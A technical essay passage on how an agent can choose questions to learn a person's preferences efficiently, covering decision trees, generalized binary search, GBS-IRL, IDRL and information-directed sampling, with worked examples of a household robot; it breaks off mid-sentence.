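When every available question splits the candidates unevenly, planning ahead can help. A complete plan is a tree that specifies the first question and the next question after each answer, until one candidate remains. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) proves that finding the tree with the lowest average number of questions is NP-complete. The proof starts from another problem with no known fast solution, which is to decide whether some selection from a list of triples covers every item in a set exactly once. Hyafil and Rivest turned the items into candidates and the triples into questions of the form "is it one of these three?", so a method that quickly found the best tree would also quickly solve the triples problem.

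The greedy rule asks the question with the most even split each time. Dasgupta proved that with *N* equally likely candidates, it needs on average at most 4 ln *N* times as many questions as the best tree. If the best tree needs *Q* questions on average, some question must remove a share of the list on the order of 1/*Q*, or the best tree could not finish so soon. The greedy rule picks that question or one that splits the list more evenly. If it kept removing 1/*Q* of the list, it would finish after about *Q* ln *N* questions. The full proof also covers groups of candidates that take longer than average to separate.

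The greedy rule sometimes needs more questions than a plan that starts more slowly. Dasgupta describes a list of candidates that form several tight clusters, each easy to search once the robot knows which one contains the right policy. The best plan uses its first questions to find that cluster, even though other questions would remove more candidates at that stage. In one such example, the best tree needs on the order of log *N* questions, and the greedy rule needs more by a factor of about log *N* / log log *N*.

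Li, Liang and Mussmann showed in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) that the loss can't grow faster than this when the candidates are equally likely. The greedy rule stays within a factor proportional to log *N* / log *Q* of the best tree, so its relative loss is smallest when even the best tree needs many questions. For the dishes, the greedy rule is optimal, at 8.4 answers on average. All these guarantees compare the rule with the best use of the same questions, so they don't ensure good results when the set of questions is poor.

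Questions may also differ in cost. In *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) analyse a greedy rule that picks the question with the largest expected number of candidates removed per unit of cost. The rule's average cost is at most 8(1 + ln *N*) times the lowest possible, for any costs, any probabilities and any number of possible answers. They estimate that earlier methods with comparable guarantees had constants above 100.

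*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) presents a method that chooses several questions at a time, because there may be no single question that narrows the list much. The method looks for a low-cost set of questions that together break the list into small enough pieces, then repeats the process on the piece that remains. Its worst-case cost is less than 3.65 log₂ *N* times the lowest possible, and its average cost is less than 7.3 log₂ *N* times the lowest possible. According to Szyfelbein's survey of earlier results, fast methods cannot avoid a logarithmic factor in most versions of the problem. The exception is the average case with equally likely candidates, equal costs and a fixed number of possible answers, which includes the simple yes-or-no search.

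### When a nearly right policy is good enough

So far, the robot has had to find exactly the right candidate. But any two of the dishwasher policies agree about fourteen of the sixteen dishes, so a robot that could tolerate being wrong about one dish in eight could pick any policy without asking anything. The owner might not accept those errors if the unsafe dish were valuable.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* builds a theory around this kind of tolerance. The distance between two candidates is the probability that they disagree about a randomly drawn situation. If the robot accepts an error rate of ε, it needs to separate only the pairs of candidates that are more than ε apart. A question *ρ-splits* a set of such pairs if each possible answer would remove at least a fraction ρ of them. A pair is removed when at least one of its members is ruled out. The *splitting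 index* ρ describes how well the available questions can split every set of pairs among the candidates near the right one.

The number of answers needed is roughly proportional to 1/ρ. For some candidates, any learner needs at least that many answers unless it searches an enormous number of situations for better questions. Dasgupta also describes a learner that needs about *d*/ρ answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* measures how varied the candidates are. That learner is far too slow to run and serves only to prove the bound.

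For speed limits, ρ is 1/2. For narrow temperature ranges that each cover a fraction ε of the dial, it is about ε. Dasgupta pictures the narrow ranges as the tips of a star, with "no temperature is acceptable" at the centre. Each question separates only one tip from the rest, so choosing questions carefully is little better than asking at random.

This analysis also shows that the difficulty depends on which candidate is right. If the owner accepts half of the dial, a few random temperatures will probably include an acceptable one, and binary search can then find both ends of the range. If the owner accepts only a thousandth of the dial, the robot will need about 1,000 tries to find an acceptable temperature. Nowak's worst-case bound covers every candidate on the list, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

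A second quantity, τ, is the probability that a randomly drawn situation gives a good split, so the robot may have to look through about 1/τ situations to find one worth asking about. In one of Dasgupta's examples, adding a small proportion of a different kind of situation to the points on the circle reduces the number of answers needed from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). The robot has to examine many more situations to find the useful ones, but the person only has to judge those.

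### When every possible policy is a candidate

An agent might try to avoid assumptions by treating every possible assignment of actions to situations as a candidate policy. An answer about one situation then rules out no actions in the others, as with the list of every possible pattern of acceptable speeds. With two possible actions in each of 1,000 situations, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Each question splits the remaining candidates exactly in half, but the agent must still ask about all 1,000 situations.

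Nowak's bound gives no guarantee here because one candidate predicts yes to every question, which makes *c*\* equal to 1. The even splits still exist, which is possible because his conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Learning takes more answers when there are more possible actions. If each situation has ten possible actions and only one is right, asking about one action at a time takes up to nine answers per situation and 5.4 on average. For 1,000 situations, that is about 5,400 answers.

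The agent can learn about one situation from another only if its list of candidates links them. Jamieson and colleagues measure the variety of a list by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of situations for which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. Across *m* situations, the candidates can produce at most (1 + *m*)ᵈ patterns. Straight lines on a chart have a VC dimension of 3, so for 1,000 situations they give at most about a billion patterns. Identifying one of these takes 30 bits instead of 1,000, although the circle example shows that the available questions may not supply those bits efficiently. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) links situations by deriving each candidate policy from a reward function.

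### When approval is rare

Suppose the owner would approve only one action in a thousand, and the robot has no idea which. An answer about an arbitrary action gives the robot about 0.011 bits of information, so it needs roughly 88 answers to gain one bit. At that rate, identifying one of a million equally likely candidates would take at least 1,750 answers on average, instead of about twenty with even splits.

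A question can be informative even when good actions are rare, because the split depends on where the candidates disagree. If they all reject 998 of the 1,000 actions and divide evenly between the other two, asking about either one yields a full bit. The low figure applies when the candidates give the robot no reason to favour one action over another.

The problem becomes severe when each judgement takes a long time. Suppose only one plan in a hundred million is good enough, and a person needs ten hours to judge a plan. Finding the first good one by trial and error would take more than 100,000 years of work. Singling out one plan in a hundred million takes only 27 bits, so if each question split the remaining possibilities evenly, 27 answers would be enough, or 270 hours of judging. The disagreement is over whether such questions exist.

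One remedy is to ask the person to compare two plans, which they can do even if neither deserves approval. Suppose the person wants one of 1,000 speeds. Asking "Is this the right speed?" could take 999 answers. Asking "Which of these two speeds is closer to what you want?" takes at most ten, because each answer shows which side of the midpoint between them the right speed is on. Comparisons also helped a simulated robot learn to do a backflip, because people could say which of two failed attempts looked more like a backflip long before the robot managed one. A person can also point out which part of a plan is wrong, which gives more information than only rejecting it.

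This reply works only if some failures are closer to success than others and the person can tell. On a combination lock that gives no sign of progress, two wrong combinations are equally wrong, so comparing them gives no information about the right one. The dishwasher example has the same problem. If the owner has no preference between two safe dishes, the owner's choice between them gives no information about the unsafe one.

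Comparisons also can't supply a good plan that the agent can't produce. A program that loses almost every game of Go to an expert may lack some basic skill, and picking out its least bad games won't necessarily teach it that skill. If each judgement takes ten hours, there is little room for trial and error, even when each comparison gives close to one bit of information. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest when attempts are quick to judge and improve gradually in ways people can see, as the backflip attempts did.

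## Finding the most contested action when the candidates are policies

With speed limits and dishes, it is easy to see how each candidate answers each question. But a policy for a whole task may cover thousands of situations, and the right action in one often depends on what happens several steps later. An agent has to work out what every candidate would do in every situation, then search every situation-action pair for the one that divides the candidates most evenly.

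### Turning reward functions into votes

GBS-IRL, the algorithm that Melo and Lopes built on Nowak's work, starts from candidate reward functions. "IRL" stands for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent reasons backwards from the actions a person considers right to a reward function that would make them right. The agent already knows what effects its actions have and lacks only the reward. The algorithm works as follows:

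1. Draw a sample of reward functions and give each one a starting weight.
2. Compute the best action in every situation under each reward function.
3. In every situation, add up the weight behind each action.
4. Ask the person about the situation where the leading action has the least support.
5. Raise the weights of the candidates that agree with the answer, lower the others, and return to step 3.

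Step 2 means solving a planning problem for each reward function *r*. The long-term value of action *a* in situation *x* is

Q(*x*, *a*) = *r*(*x*, *a*) + γ Σ_*y* P(*y* | *x*, *a*) max_*b* Q(*y*, *b*)

P(*y* | *x*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to situation *y*. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best action is the one with the highest Q. If two reward functions recommend the same actions everywhere, the agent can drop one and add its weight to the other.

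Step 3 is a weighted vote. Let *h*(*x*, *a*) be +1 if candidate *h* counts *a* among the best actions in *x*, and −1 if it doesn't, and let *p*(*h*) be the candidate's weight. The support for the leading action is

W(*x*) = max_*a* Σ_*h* *p*(*h*) *h*(*x*, *a*)

If each candidate has one best action and the leading action has a share *s* of the weight, W is 2*s* − 1. It is 1 when all the candidates agree, and it falls as *s* shrinks.

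In this form the person names the right action, so there are as many possible answers as actions. Melo and Lopes point out that the agent can instead ask, "Is action *a* right in situation *x*?" Each candidate then predicts yes or no for each situation-action pair, and the agent picks the pair for which Σ *p*(*h*) *h*(*x*, *a*) is closest to zero. This is generalized binary search with the pairs as questions.

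The two forms can lead the agent to different situations. Suppose the household robot's candidates vote like this:

| Situation | Share of the weight behind each action | W | Information from "Which action is right?" | Information from the best yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child is in the doorway | wait 25%, go round 25%, turn back 25%, put the plates down 25% | −0.5 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
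| The glasses are still wet | dry them 50%, leave them 50% | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| There is post on the table | leave it 90%, stack it 10% | 0.8 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

If the owner can name the right action, the robot should ask what to do about the child in the doorway, where W is lowest and the candidates disagree most. If the owner will only say yes or no, the robot should ask whether to dry the glasses, because no single action in the doorway case has close to half of the weight.

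### Ten questions for 16,875 situations

Melo and Lopes tested GBS-IRL in 2013 with simulated answers that were right 90% of the time. Each run started with 500 randomly generated reward functions, including the right one, and the results are averages over 200 runs. The agent always asked which action was right. After each answer, it multiplied a candidate's weight by 0.9 if the candidate matched the answer and by 0.1 if it didn't, so a wrong answer didn't eliminate a candidate.

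In one task, the agent drove a fast car through slower traffic, with five lanes to choose from and 16,875 possible situations. It needed only about ten questions to identify the right reward function. It needed about twenty in a grid of nine rooms, some of them traps with a single exit, although the grid had only 900 situations and four possible moves. The right reward function for the grid gave a reward only at the goal, and the other candidates were similarly sparse. Melo and Lopes suggest that many candidates therefore recommended the same moves over much of the grid, which made them hard to tell apart.

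The number of questions depends much more on the list of candidates than on the number of situations. The driving task has 5¹⁶⁸⁷⁵ possible policies, and finding the right one among all of them would have taken more than 39,000 bits of information, while finding one of 500 takes about nine. With perfect answers, nine yes-or-no questions could in principle have been enough, or four questions asking which lane was correct.

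Starting from reward functions doesn't shorten the list by itself. Every policy is the best one for some reward function, so a rich enough set of reward functions brings back every possible policy and the need to ask about every situation. The driving result therefore shows that an agent can search a short list quickly even in a large task, but not how to draw up a short list that contains what a real driver wants.

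The method also needs a model of the task accurate enough to plan with. Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) argue in *Active Imitation Learning* that this requirement has limited inverse reinforcement learning with chosen questions to small problems. Their agent instead learns the policy directly. It needs a simulator that can show what happens when it follows a given policy, but not a planner that can find the best policy for each reward function.

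### Counting disagreement and valuing an answer

Melo and Lopes compared their rule with *imitation query-by-committee*, a rule from 2011 that also looks for disagreement but measures it differently. If *n*(*x*, *a*) of the *N* candidates count action *a* among the best in situation *x*, the rule asks about the situation with the highest

VE(*x*) = −Σ_*a* (*n*(*x*, *a*)/*N*) log(*n*(*x*, *a*)/*N*)

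Imitation query-by-committee uses the entropy of the vote, which depends on the shares of all the actions, while GBS-IRL uses only the leading action's share. Suppose the candidates split 50/50 between two actions in one situation, and 60/10/10/10/10 among five actions in another. GBS-IRL queries the first situation because its leading action has 50% of the vote rather than 60%. Imitation query-by-committee queries the second because its entropy is 1.77 bits rather than 1. With yes-or-no questions and equal weights, the two rules always agree, as do all measures of how even a split is.

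The two rules performed about equally well in the driving and trap tasks, which had few actions. In randomly generated tasks with 50 or 100 situations, imitation query-by-committee did worse relative to the other rule when the number of actions rose from five to ten. Melo and Lopes attribute this to the way it counts disagreement over every action, even though the agent needs only one good action in each situation.

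Neither rule takes into account how much harm a wrong choice would do. Suppose the robot's candidates are split 50/50 over which hook to hang the mugs on, and a wrong choice causes the owner 1 point of annoyance. The candidates are also split 90/10 over which of two shelves can hold the heavy pans, and a wrong choice there causes 100 points. Asking about the mugs provides a full bit of information but prevents only half a point of annoyance on average. Asking about the pans provides less than half a bit but prevents ten points on average, because without the answer the robot would follow the majority and have a 10% chance of being wrong.

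*Expected myopic gain* measures this saving. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), adapted it to questions about which action a person would take. For each possible answer, the agent updates its weights and computes the policy it would then follow. It compares that policy's long-term value with the value of the policy it would have followed without asking, judging both by the updated weights. It then averages the difference over the possible answers:

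EMG(*q*) = Σ_*o* P(*o*) [V(policy after answer *o*) − V(policy before asking)]

"Myopic" means that the calculation ignores questions the agent might ask later. The value V is measured from the agent's current situation, so a question has a gain only if some answer would change what the agent does in places it may reach. A question about a place it will never reach can still have a gain, because the answer may reveal something about the reward elsewhere.

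When the reward is the only unknown, a policy's average value over all the candidate reward functions equals its value under their weighted average, so the agent can plan once with the average reward function instead of once for every candidate. But it still needs a new plan for every possible answer to every question it considers. In the driving task of Melo and Lopes, with 16,875 situations and five possible answers, it could need more than 84,000 plans before each question. GBS-IRL only has to add up weights, because it has already computed every candidate's best actions.

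Cohn and colleagues compared expected myopic gain with Active Sampling, an early version of the Melo and Lopes method that asks where the candidates' choices are most uncertain. In a grid of 441 squares with 2,500 candidate reward functions, the result depended on the discount factor:

- **0.2:** A reward three steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so only the squares near the start matter. Expected myopic gain asked about those, while Active Sampling did about as well as random questions.
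- **0.99:** The difference shrank, and Active Sampling was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions.
- **0.999:** Expected myopic gain was ahead again. Nearly all the value now came from where the agent settled in the long run, and its questions mapped out that area.

Computing time mattered in a simulated driving task with infinitely many situations, where the agent could only score a random selection of questions. Active Sampling scored each question about 200 times faster than expected myopic gain, so it found a better question when the agent had less than about three seconds. Expected myopic gain did better with more time. A hybrid did at least as well as either method at every time limit. It used Active Sampling to rank 16 random questions, then scored them in that order with expected myopic gain until time ran out.

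Melo and Lopes found no such advantage for expected myopic gain. In small random tasks, GBS-IRL chose the right action slightly more often, and the policies performed about equally well. This is probably because the tasks had no structure that made some situations much more important than others, so there was little benefit in focusing on the important ones.

Judah and colleagues describe a case where asking about contested situations is useless. An agent learning to balance a bicycle may be very unsure what to do once the bicycle has begun an unavoidable fall, but no action can help by then. An ordinary active learner tends to ask about such situations, which wastes the person's time. The agent should ask about situations that the right policy would get into. It hasn't learned that policy yet, so Judah and colleagues propose running the policies learned so far in the simulator and choosing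 questions from the situations that come up.

### Estimating a split from a few samples

GBS-IRL can count votes because it works with a fixed sample of 500 candidates. If a policy has a hundred adjustable numbers, the agent cannot list the candidates that fit the answers so far, but it may be able to draw some at random. The fraction of the drawn policies that predict yes then estimates the split.

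A rough estimate of the split is good enough. With 100 random policies and a true split of 50/50, the estimate will usually be within ten percentage points. If the agent mistakes a 40/60 split for an even one, it loses little, since a 40/60 question still yields 0.97 bits.

An agent can screen questions with as few as two policies. In *Query by committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training a committee of learners on the same data and asking about the example on which they disagree most. In the two-member version, which Freund and colleagues analysed, the agent takes examples as they come, draws two random candidates that fit the answers so far, and asks for the label only if they disagree.

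If a fraction *p* of the candidates predict yes, two random candidates disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A 50/50 question therefore passes the screen half the time and a 99/1 question only about 2% of the time, so the agent favours even splits without counting the candidates. This probability is also the expected fraction of candidates that the answer removes, as in Dasgupta's measure.

The screen can only pass questions that arrive. If 99% of them split the candidates 99/1 and the rest split them evenly, about four in five of the questions that pass will still be 99/1 splits. Freund and colleagues therefore guarantee that the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of questions only when the average information from each question stays above some fixed positive amount.

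Drawing random candidates that fit the answers is often the hard part. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli did this for policies with 12 to 100 parameters in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Their method moves through the space of parameters in random steps and spends most of its time where the policies fit the answers well. The answers came from an evaluator who compared two short *trajectories*, or sequences of situations and actions, from the same starting point and chose the one closer to what the right policy would have done.

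To find a useful comparison, the agent picked a starting point, drew two policies and ran each for a few steps. If the trajectories differed enough, it showed them to the evaluator. Otherwise, it tried another starting point. Wilson and colleagues call this *query by disagreement*. Each policy predicts that the evaluator will prefer its own trajectory, so the answer counts against at least one of them. This doesn't guarantee an even split, because most of the other candidates may predict the same answer.

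A more selective rule, *expected belief change*, generates many such comparisons and picks the one whose answer would change the candidates' weights most on average. It took about ten times as long to compute and did slightly better in three of the four simulated tasks.

Choosing comparisons by expected belief change helped a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others. When a weak car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill, it took more than 500 random comparisons to match 50 chosen ones. Many different parameter settings made the car behave almost identically, so random pairs often showed the evaluator two trajectories that were hard to tell apart. But random comparisons did nearly as well as chosen ones at teaching a simulated two-part robot to swing up into a handstand, where 25 comparisons were enough. They also did well at balancing a bicycle, because every trajectory started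 close to balance, where it soon became clear which policies were bad.

The candidates can also be descriptions in words. A language model could write twenty descriptions of what an owner might want from a kitchen robot, suggest yes-or-no questions, and predict the answer that each description implies. A program could then count the predicted answers and ask the question that splits them most evenly. This would avoid having to express the owner's wishes as numbers, but if the model wrongly predicts the answer that the right description implies, a truthful answer from the owner will count against that description.

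### Splitting policies instead of reward parameters

An agent that measures its progress by how much it has learned about a reward function's parameters can end up asking questions whose answers don't affect what it does. Suppose the plate-carrying robot considers ten possible strengths of the owner's dislike of broken plates for each of the sixteen speed limits. If the strength never affects the best speed, these 160 reward functions produce only sixteen policies. A question about the strength could rule out half the reward functions without ruling out any policies. Finding the exact reward function takes 7.3 bits, but only four of those bits affect how the robot moves.

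GBS-IRL avoids this waste because it counts votes for actions, but it can still use questions on differences between policies that hardly affect the result. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid both problems. In its example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four kinds of food, but only two routes worth considering. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn. The robot therefore needs two ratings instead of four, and a single comparison of the apple with the corn would also be enough.

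To choose a question, IDRL first finds the policies that could still be the best. It draws reward functions at random from those that fit the answers so far and computes the best policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain and asks the question expected to give the most information about that difference. It doesn't try to learn the exact reward of either policy, or to choose between two policies that are sure to do almost equally well.

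Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The agents could ask for 20 numerical ratings of short clips. The table shows the *regret*, which is how far the learned policy's total reward fell short of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved:

| How the agent chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
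| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, finding its candidate policies only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing the questions that would give the most information about the reward function worked no better than choosing questions at random. Those questions were spread over everywhere the robot could go, while IDRL first asked about clips near the start and moved on as the robot's policy improved. In the swimming task, IDRL found much better policies without necessarily having a more accurate reward model overall.

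IDRL took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the simpler methods, mainly because it kept recomputing its candidate policies. Its advantage was less consistent in other experiments. In a simple driving task, it did only slightly better than choosing questions to maximise information about the reward. In a set of standard movement tasks, using neural networks and 1,400 simulated comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions in a few tasks.

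Whether a parameter is irrelevant depends on where the agent will use what it learns. If the food-collecting robot later gets more moves, it may be able to reach the pear, and would then need to know whether the person likes it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward function for other environments.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a measure of how similar two reward functions are in the setting where the agent will work. For example, two reward functions might count as similar if they predict the same human choices in that setting or rank trajectories the same way. For each possible question, the agent considers which reward functions would remain plausible after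 each answer, then asks the question expected to leave those functions most similar to one another. Maximising information about the parameters is the special case in which the designer wants to know the parameters themselves.

In one simulated test, an agent learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking about one model of robot arm, but the result was meant for another model. In a second, the agent learned a measure of writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to comments on a philosophy forum. In both tests, and in one with artificial data, choosing questions to suit the final setting worked better than choosing them to maximise information about the parameters. The largest improvement was 85%. The designer must know something about the final setting in advance, such as which trajectories are likely there.

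### A bound for good-or-bad labels

None of these experiments shows how many answers an agent could need in general. Kong and Yang (2023) proved an upper limit in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* for an agent that asks only whether an action is good or bad in a given situation. The right policy takes the most good actions over a task of *H* steps, so it may take a bad action now to reach better situations later.

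The agent first explores without any feedback and records the situation-action pairs it comes across. It then chooses which pairs to ask a person about, using a family of models that each give the probability that the person will call an action good. For each pair, it finds the largest disagreement between any two models that nearly agree on the pairs already chosen, and it adds the pair with the highest such value to its list. The person labels the whole list, and the agent fits a model to the labels and plans a policy without asking more questions.

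Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most proportional to

*H d*² / Δ²

Here *d* measures how varied the family of models is. If the models score actions by a weighted sum of features, *d* is roughly the number of features. The margin Δ is the person's chance of answering correctly minus one half. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time on every question has a Δ of 0.3. If that falls to 60%, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is nine times as high.

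The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is or how close the agent must get to the best policy. Once the agent has correctly learned which actions are good, it can improve its policy by exploring and planning, without more help from the person. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent checks the reward at every step, and getting twice as close to the best policy can take four times as many checks.

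The guarantee requires the family to contain a correct model of the person's answers, and Δ must hold for every pair, including borderline ones. If the person is undecided about even one action, Δ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless, although Kong and Yang also describe a version with a weaker condition.

The agent also chooses its whole list before it gets any answers. This lets the person label everything in one sitting, but it gives up the main advantage of binary search, which is using each answer to choose the next question. With the sixteen speed limits, the agent would need fifteen questions instead of four.

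Choosing the questions still helped in a small simulation. Kong and Yang's agent needed about 70 labels to get within 0.02 of the best possible policy, compared with about 200 for an agent that didn't choose its questions. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 labels and 2,000 steps in the environment, even though the simulated person's answers were only slightly better than chance (Δ = 0.05).

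## The price of asking a question by acting

When the robot tests a speed by carrying plates at it, the most informative trip has a 50% chance of being too fast. With sixteen equally likely limits, speed *s* is too fast with probability (*s* − 1)/16. Feedback on a trip at speed 9 therefore gives the robot one bit of information, but the trip is too fast half the time. A trip at speed 1 is always acceptable, so feedback on it teaches the robot nothing.

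The robot can avoid some refusals by making more trips:

| Plan | Average trips | Most trips | Average refusals | Most refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always split the limits evenly | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Try 6, 10, 13, 15 and 16, then climb | 4.4 | 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Climb one step at a time from speed 2 | 8.4 | 15 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the second plan, the robot works through the five speeds until the owner refuses one. It then returns to the last speed it knows is acceptable and increases the speed one step at a time. This adds one trip to the worst case and halves the largest possible number of refusals.

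### Two agents with the same limit on mistakes

Suppose that each situation has two possible actions, only one of them right, and that the owner's answers are always correct. One agent deals with situations as they arise and takes the action that most of its remaining candidate policies would take. The other seeks out the situations where its candidates are most evenly divided, and also follows the majority. Each makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, by the halving argument.

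The second agent can finish sooner. If it can always find a tie, each answer removes half of its list, whether it acted rightly or wrongly. With 1,024 candidates, it finishes after ten answers and makes five mistakes on average. The first agent may face situations that split its candidates 90/10. Each answer then provides 0.47 bits, so at that rate the agent needs about 21 answers to gain ten bits, but makes only about two mistakes. It could also go for years without meeting a contested situation, and make its remaining mistakes after that.

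Seeking ties is therefore a reasonable way to learn quickly when mistakes do little harm. But the second agent must follow the majority when the split is uneven. If it took the minority's action in a 90/10 split, it would be wrong nine times in ten, and each mistake would remove only a tenth of the candidate policies.

### What the limit leaves out

The log₂ *N* bound limits the number of mistakes, not the damage they do. An agent that looks for situations where the candidate policies are evenly split will go to one whether the policies disagree about a mug hook or a gas tap.

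A yes-or-no answer may also not show how bad a mistake was. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that might break vases on its way across a room. Breaking one is a mild harm on carpet and a severe harm on a hard floor. If the person only approves or disapproves of actions, the robot treats every disapproved action as severe. It can also ask how severe the harm is, but that takes the person more effort, so the method also accounts for how much effort each kind of answer takes and how likely the person is to give it.

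Wrong answers from the owner cause a different problem by prolonging the questioning. If one answer in ten is wrong, an even split provides only 0.53 bits, so the log₂ *N* limit no longer holds. The agent that seeks ties then needs about twice as many questions, and it still acts wrongly in about half of them.

The limit also assumes that the agent learns something whenever it acts. A robot that always takes the action most candidates accept will carry plates at speed 1 forever. It will make no mistakes, but it won't find out that the owner would have accepted speed 11.

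### Asking first, and what the answer is worth

An agent can often avoid the damage by asking about an action before taking it. The owner's time then becomes the main cost, and the robot has to decide whether an answer is worth an interruption. The *expected value of information* is the improvement that the robot expects in its next decision:

VOI = Σ_*o* P(*o*) max_*a* E[U(*a*) | *o*] − max_*a* E[U(*a*)]

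Here *o* is a possible answer and U(*a*) is the value of taking action *a*. The result is zero if no answer would change what the robot does, as with expected myopic gain, which applies the same idea to whole policies.

Suppose a trip at an acceptable speed earns points equal to the speed, while a trip that is too fast breaks a plate and loses 20 points. Without asking, the robot's best choice is speed 1, which earns one point. If it first asks about speed 9, it earns nine points after a yes and one after a no, or five on average if the two answers are equally likely. Asking therefore gains four points on average, so the robot should ask when the penalty for interrupting the owner is less than four points.

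Finding out by moving at speed 9 loses many more points, because that trip has an expected value of −5.5, which is 6.5 points worse than speed 1. The answer would add four points to each later trip, so the experiment is worthwhile if there are at least two more. Trying speed 4 gives up only 1.5 points and adds 2.4 to each later trip. Counting only what this one answer adds, speed 4 is the better experiment if there are up to three later trips, and speed 9 is better if there are more.

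In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) built a robot that makes this calculation as it works. They first trained it on many versions of a task, so that it can estimate the long-term value of each action under each set of preferences the person might have. At every step, the robot considers pairs of actions and estimates how much the person's choice between them would improve its next action. It asks about the best pair only if the expected improvement exceeds a threshold.

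Myers and colleagues tested the value-of-information method with 22 people and a simulated car on a busy motorway. The car asked 8.24 questions on average with this method, compared with 10.33 when it asked whenever the value of its best action was uncertain. Of those 10.33 questions, 8.51 repeated the previous one. Among participants who cared most about speed, the car's average speed was 7.9% away from what they wanted with the value-of-information method, 11.3% when it asked at random times, and 14.7% when it asked whenever it was uncertain.

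The study assumed that people could answer immediately, which is doubtful in real traffic. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a simpler rule, in which an agent can request a comparison at a fixed cost and does so only when its two best actions have similar expected rewards. This rule takes little computation, but two actions may look similar because they are almost equally good, and then the answer helps very little.

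Valuing one answer at a time has a more serious weakness, which Russo and Van Roy (2014) demonstrate with two actions in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. One action is known to succeed half the time. The other succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and the agent doesn't know which. If the higher rate has a probability of one in five, a single success raises the second action's expected success rate to only 46%. The agent would still choose the first action, so the value of trying the second once is zero. The agent therefore never tries it, even though two successes in a row would change its choice.

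The same weakness can stop the agent from splitting the candidates in half. In another of their examples, restated here as a list search, the agent is looking for one rewarding item among, say, 1,024. It can test any group of items at once, and it has a fallback that gives half the reward of the right item. Testing half the list cannot identify the item immediately, so the rule assigns that test no value. Testing a single item might, so the agent checks items one by one and may need 1,023 tests instead of ten.

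### Weighing the loss against the information

Russo and Van Roy's remedy is *information-directed sampling*. For each action, the agent calculates the expected loss Δ, which is how far the action's expected reward falls short of what the agent would earn if it knew the best action. It also calculates *g*, the expected information about which action is best. It then chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the lowest value of

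Δ² / *g*

Because the loss is squared, an action with twice the expected loss must provide four times the information to be equally attractive. It is never necessary to mix more than two actions.

With the plate-breaking penalty, knowing the limit would earn the robot 8.5 points per trip on average. Four of its options compare as follows:

| Speed | Chance of refusal | Information *g* | Expected loss Δ | Δ²/*g* |
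|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 bits | 7.5 | infinite |
| 2 | 6% | 0.34 bits | 7.9 | 184 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.70 bits | 9.0 | 116 |
| 9 | 50% | 1 bit | 14.0 | 196 |

No other speed has a lower ratio than speed 4, so the robot starts there. It avoids speed 1, from which it would learn nothing, and speed 9, whose loss would probably be too high. If a trip that was too fast simply earned nothing, speed 9 would give the most information and the lowest expected loss, and the robot would choose it. For the same reason, information-directed sampling becomes binary search in the example with 1,024 items.

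The method's expected total loss over *T* steps is at most √(Ψ*HT*), where Ψ is the average ratio and *H* is the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best. If the ratio stays bounded, the average loss per step falls towards zero. Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio never exceeds half the number of actions if the best and worst possible rewards differ by at most one unit.

The ratio does not depend on how many steps remain, although the plates example shows that that number can change which experiment is best. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) describes a version with an adjustable parameter that controls how much the agent explores.

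*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) uses one-bit preferences between trajectories as feedback, and its agent maximises the sum of expected value and information instead of minimising a ratio. With such a sum, the designer must choose carefully what the agent is rewarded for learning. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that can display all its products and let each customer pick a favourite. If the shop's objective includes a large enough bonus for learning the customer's full ranking, the shop will hide the favourite to discover the second choice, which it doesn't need to know.

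Information-directed sampling also looks only one answer ahead. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) constructs a case where trying one action twice reveals the best choice, but the first try gives no useful information. An agent that always maximises the information in the next answer therefore never tries that action.

### When to stop asking

As the robot learns more, further questions may no longer be worth the owner's time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give each question a cost and subtract it from the information that the question is expected to provide about the person's reward function. Their Theorem 3 states that the robot should stop if and only if the best available question has a negative result:

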